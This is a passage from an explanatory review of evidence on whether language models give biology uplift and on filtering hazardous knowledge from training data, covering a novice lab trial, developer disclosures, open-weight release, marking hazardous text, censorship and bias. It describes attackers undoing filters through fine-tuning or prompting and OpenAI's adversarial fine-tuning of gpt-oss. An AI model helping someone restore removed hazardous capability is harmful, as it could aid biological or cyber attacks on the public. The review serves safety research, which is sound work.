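*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model a virology workflow. They received training only in laboratory safety and how to use language models, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

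Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

People with AI got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI was useless.

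So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 8 participants, which found no evidence of a benefit, and one with 10, whose results tended to favour AI but which was too small to be conclusive. No trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet, and those models are considerably stronger than the ones Hong and colleagues tested.

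### Know-how outside the text

The laboratory trial suggests that some of what the novices lacked was not in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstration may be a better way to teach skills such as keeping a culture sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

But missing hand skills don't explain all the failures. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. The models were least reliable on a DNA assembly task, where they often recommended the wrong materials or gave incorrect sequences. These are errors in precise written detail, and newer models may already make fewer of them.

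The participants also had trouble using the models well. A novice may not know which question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong, and 40 per cent of those with AI never gave a model a picture of their work. A more experienced person might have benefited more from the same models.

Researchers disagree about how much protection unwritten know-how provides. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later analysis arguing that trials of this kind understate the risk because people exaggerate the barrier posed by needing such know-how. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, someone who helped run the trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

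The important question for filtering is how much practical know-how a model can rebuild from ordinary scientific text. Results on the Virology Capabilities Test show that unfiltered models have a good deal of this know-how, at least in a form they can put into words. But the main experiments that filtered hazardous proxy knowledge out of training text measured the result with WMDP, on models that were probably too weak to do well on harder tests. It is therefore unknown whether a strong model could still troubleshoot an experiment after filtering, even if its recall of specialist facts had fallen to chance.

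## What developers disclose and the dispute over removal before training

The experiments on filtering hazardous text used small or undisclosed research models. For the models people use, outsiders depend on what developers publish. To judge how concentrated hazardous knowledge is in the training data, they would need to know what subject a filter targeted, how much text it removed and how much the model's abilities changed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had given precise details of its filtering.

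### What developers say they remove

Developers' reports tend to describe harmful text in general terms. According to a survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier, Google's report on Gemma, a family of open-weight models, says only that filtering uses simple rules and classifiers and is meant "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". Google's Gemini report says the company removes harmful content according to its policy. Of the reports on two Chinese models, Qwen's describes a toxicity classifier, while DeepSeek-V3's mentions no strategy for removing harmful text. Readers can't tell from such wording whether a filter also screened for virology.

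Accounts differ on what Meta removed from Llama 3's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier say that Meta detected toxic text but did not remove it, and used the labels at a later stage. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite the Llama 3 report as an example of a developer removing websites with unsafe or adult content. Both may be right, since a developer can block some websites and only label pages from the rest.

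In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The model still did better than its predecessor.

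The reported figures cover the subject and the effect of the removal but not the amount removed, so O'Brien and colleagues' complaint still partly applies. The removal may also have come too late to count as removal before training. Kimi's technical blog describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that Moonshot didn't repeat the original pretraining. If so, the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from the web, and the 9.5-point gap measures only what the removed material would have added during later training. A small drop could then mean that the knowledge is spread through ordinary programming text, or that K3 had been trained on the rare documents before anyone removed them.

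*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make its open-weight gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible by training it further on biology and hacking tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is useful evidence about whether to release gpt-oss, but it can't show how much filtering the training data reduced the risk, because OpenAI didn't compare the model with an unfiltered version.

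Thinking Machines, another developer of open-weight models, treats the matter as unsettled. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Separating them should be easier if the dangerous capabilities depend on a few specialist documents than if they follow from ordinary science.

### Open-weight models and the case for removal

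The main argument for filtering is that nobody can trick a model into revealing something it never learned. This matters most for open-weight models, because a company can monitor a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone has downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that strict filtering is one of the most promising safeguards for such models, since undoing it often takes much more fine-tuning than undoing safety measures added after pretraining. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model openly.

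The reply is that an attacker can fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues originally played down the risk from prompting, because a person who can search for a document doesn't need a model to find it. A member of their team has since called that a misjudgement based on the chatbots of 2025. By autumn 2026, AI agents could run experiments around the clock and greatly helped even people who already knew how to do the work. The researcher now says that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution.

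Concentration can strengthen or weaken the case for removal, as it did with the public viral sequences removed from protein models. A filter is more likely to prevent a model from learning a fact that only three documents state, but if those documents are easy to find, an attacker can put all of them in a single prompt.

### The cost to useful biology and medicine

The main argument against filtering is that it removes too much useful science. Anthropic staff have said publicly that this is why the company doesn't rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. When they removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in these fields changed relatively little, and broader filters had mixed results. They concluded that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. They also expected filtering to matter less as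 models increasingly do their own research. Anthropic prefers to check conversations with classifiers, which it can update when new attacks appear.

This argument depends on the knowledge being repeated or easy to infer. If removing the specialist text changes little, the model must be getting the knowledge from ordinary scientific text or from its own searches. But the statement included no figures, and "relatively little" could describe the one-third drop in above-chance score that Chen and colleagues measured.

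The *Deep Ignorance* team member replied that no one should give up on filtering before knowing details such as how thorough Anthropic's filter was and whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks. What replaced the removed text also matters. In the team's experiments, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

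Replacement can restore only what other documents also contain, so a useful vaccine result that appears only in one removed paper would be lost. Replacement could also do harm if, as Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest, repeating general biology text strengthens a model's knowledge of any hazardous facts the filter missed. The near-chance fill-in scores suggest that this did little harm in a model with 7 billion parameters, but a larger model might learn more from the same text.

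Another suggestion is to train two models. Most people would use one trained on filtered data, while registered scientists would use a copy trained further on the removed material. The copy would need the least extra training if the hazardous knowledge is concentrated, because there would be less removed material to train on. The approach would work only for models that stay on a company's servers.

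Another objection to filtering applies regardless of how many documents contain the hazardous knowledge. A model that can search the web needs some other safeguard to stop it from using a dangerous page it finds, and if that safeguard works, filtering may be unnecessary. This argument is reasonable for hosted models, although filtering is still useful as a backup if the other safeguard fails. It is much weaker for downloaded models, because users can remove most other safeguards.

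### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

*Mark, Don't Erase*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at the technology company NAVER, proposes keeping the hazardous text, arguing that filtering destroys material with legitimate scientific uses. It also points out that a developer who filters must train a new model whenever the definition of "hazardous" changes.

In the NAVER method, a finished model trains on biology text in which a special marker comes before each hazardous sentence. It then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, so users should get refusals. Typing the marker into a question slightly increased the share of hazardous questions that the model refused.

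The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training in a 14-billion-parameter model. The last column is an average over general biology, virology and non-science subjects.

| Training | WMDP biology | Harmless subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal only | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Scores can fall below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The experiment didn't include a model pretrained on filtered data, so it doesn't show whether marking is better than filtering.

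The researchers argue that a model can identify which questions to refuse only if it has learned the hazardous answers. To test this, they varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training data from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). When the questions required written answers, the marked model refused 88 per cent of the hazardous ones, but also 30 per cent of those in a general virology test.

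The main caveat, which the researchers state, is that marking protects only a model that stays on a company's servers. It isn't designed to stop someone who has the weights, so it can't replace filtering in an open-weight release. The researchers have also tested it only in further training of finished models, not from the start of pretraining.

Marking hazardous sentences depends less than filtering on whether the knowledge is concentrated in rare documents, because marking tries to control what the model will answer rather than what it knows. A model can learn a fact from many ordinary documents and still refuse to state it. But the developer still has to identify the hazardous sentences, which the researchers did with a keyword-based score. When they marked fewer sentences, the model answered more WMDP questions correctly.

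### Filters as tools for censors

Developers could use the same kind of filter to remove virology from training data or to remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making models safe also help governments and companies that want to control information. They count a use as misuse if it violates human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users. Pretraining filters are among the hardest tools for a censor to use because they require training a new model. They also have the deepest effect, since users can sometimes get around a refusal but can't get a model to reproduce information that was never in its training data.

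Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to remove politically "problematic" text from training data. They also cite research in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship had shaped their Chinese training text.

Repetition also makes it harder to censor a model by filtering its training data. A censor could easily remove reports of a local protest from two websites, but would find it hard to remove accounts of an event described in histories, novels and news archives around the world. The Simplified Chinese example suggests that a state can get around this by controlling what people publish in one language. Gaber and colleagues' finding that models transferred little knowledge between languages is consistent with this. A model could be trained on thousands of English accounts of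 an event and still give the censored version in Chinese.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss the objections that governments have other means of censorship, such as banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies can limit abuse. They don't want alignment research to stop. They recommend competition between developers and more openness about methods, including, at a minimum, access for independent auditors. Auditing may suit hazard filters better than full publication, since a public list of what a filter removed could help someone find the material.

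### Side effects on text about women

Filters for offensive language tend to remove text about women more often than text about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, using a database of 10.8 million people to identify the gender and origin of the people mentioned. They grouped people as Western or "post-colonial", which includes some minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

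| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words, mostly sexual | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

Most of the gaps for the harm filters are small. Pornography partly explains them, since pornographic actor was the occupation these filters removed most often among Western women. A developer would therefore probably want some of the removals. The quality filter instead removed men more often.

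These figures cover text about people, not text by them. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite separate work suggesting that filters for English can exclude text by people who use non-standard varieties of the language.

None of the seven filters looked for knowledge about weapons, so the same gaps may not appear in a hazard filter. A virology filter could have its own bias, for example by removing more writing about regions where outbreaks are common. O'Brien and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged some text about the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a reason to check. Any such side effect should be small if the hazardous knowledge is in a few hundred documents, but could be substantial if a developer has to remove 8 per cent of the corpus.

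### Why quality filtering is a different problem

Developers filter training data mostly to remove spam and badly written pages, rather than hazardous material, because they expect models to learn more from good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) found that with enough computing power, models may learn best with no quality filter.

Researchers took samples of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models on each version and measured how well the models predicted text from cleaner collections. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped the larger models, perhaps because related words still appeared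 together.

For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that training on unfiltered text would outperform training on filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation they cite for the largest training runs, so quality filters remain useful for now. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the samples tested, which contained at most 10 billion tokens.

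Hazard filters could still be useful despite this finding, because they are meant to make a model worse at one subject, even if the text they remove is excellent. Quality filters are meant to make a model better at predicting good text, so they have no purpose if the model can cope with the bad text. They are also poor at removing harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-based filter kept at least 90 per cent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

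If anything, Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that hazard filtering will get harder. If large models can learn from scrambled documents, they can probably also learn from fragments of hazardous text that a filter leaves behind. In the larger samples, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text only after repeated training. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about ten passes. Each pass exposes the model again to every document the hazard filter missed, so it could remember a fact that would otherwise be too rare to learn.

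Mohri and colleagues also looked at documents in Common Crawl that matched keywords from exam questions. For college biology and medical genetics, only about one in ten of these documents supported the correct answer, and most of the rest were either just related to it or irrelevant. If the same is true of hazardous facts, a keyword filter would remove many documents for each one that states the fact. A developer who stopped filtering for quality would also have nearly 50 times as much text to check for hazards as one who used the strictest of the five filters.
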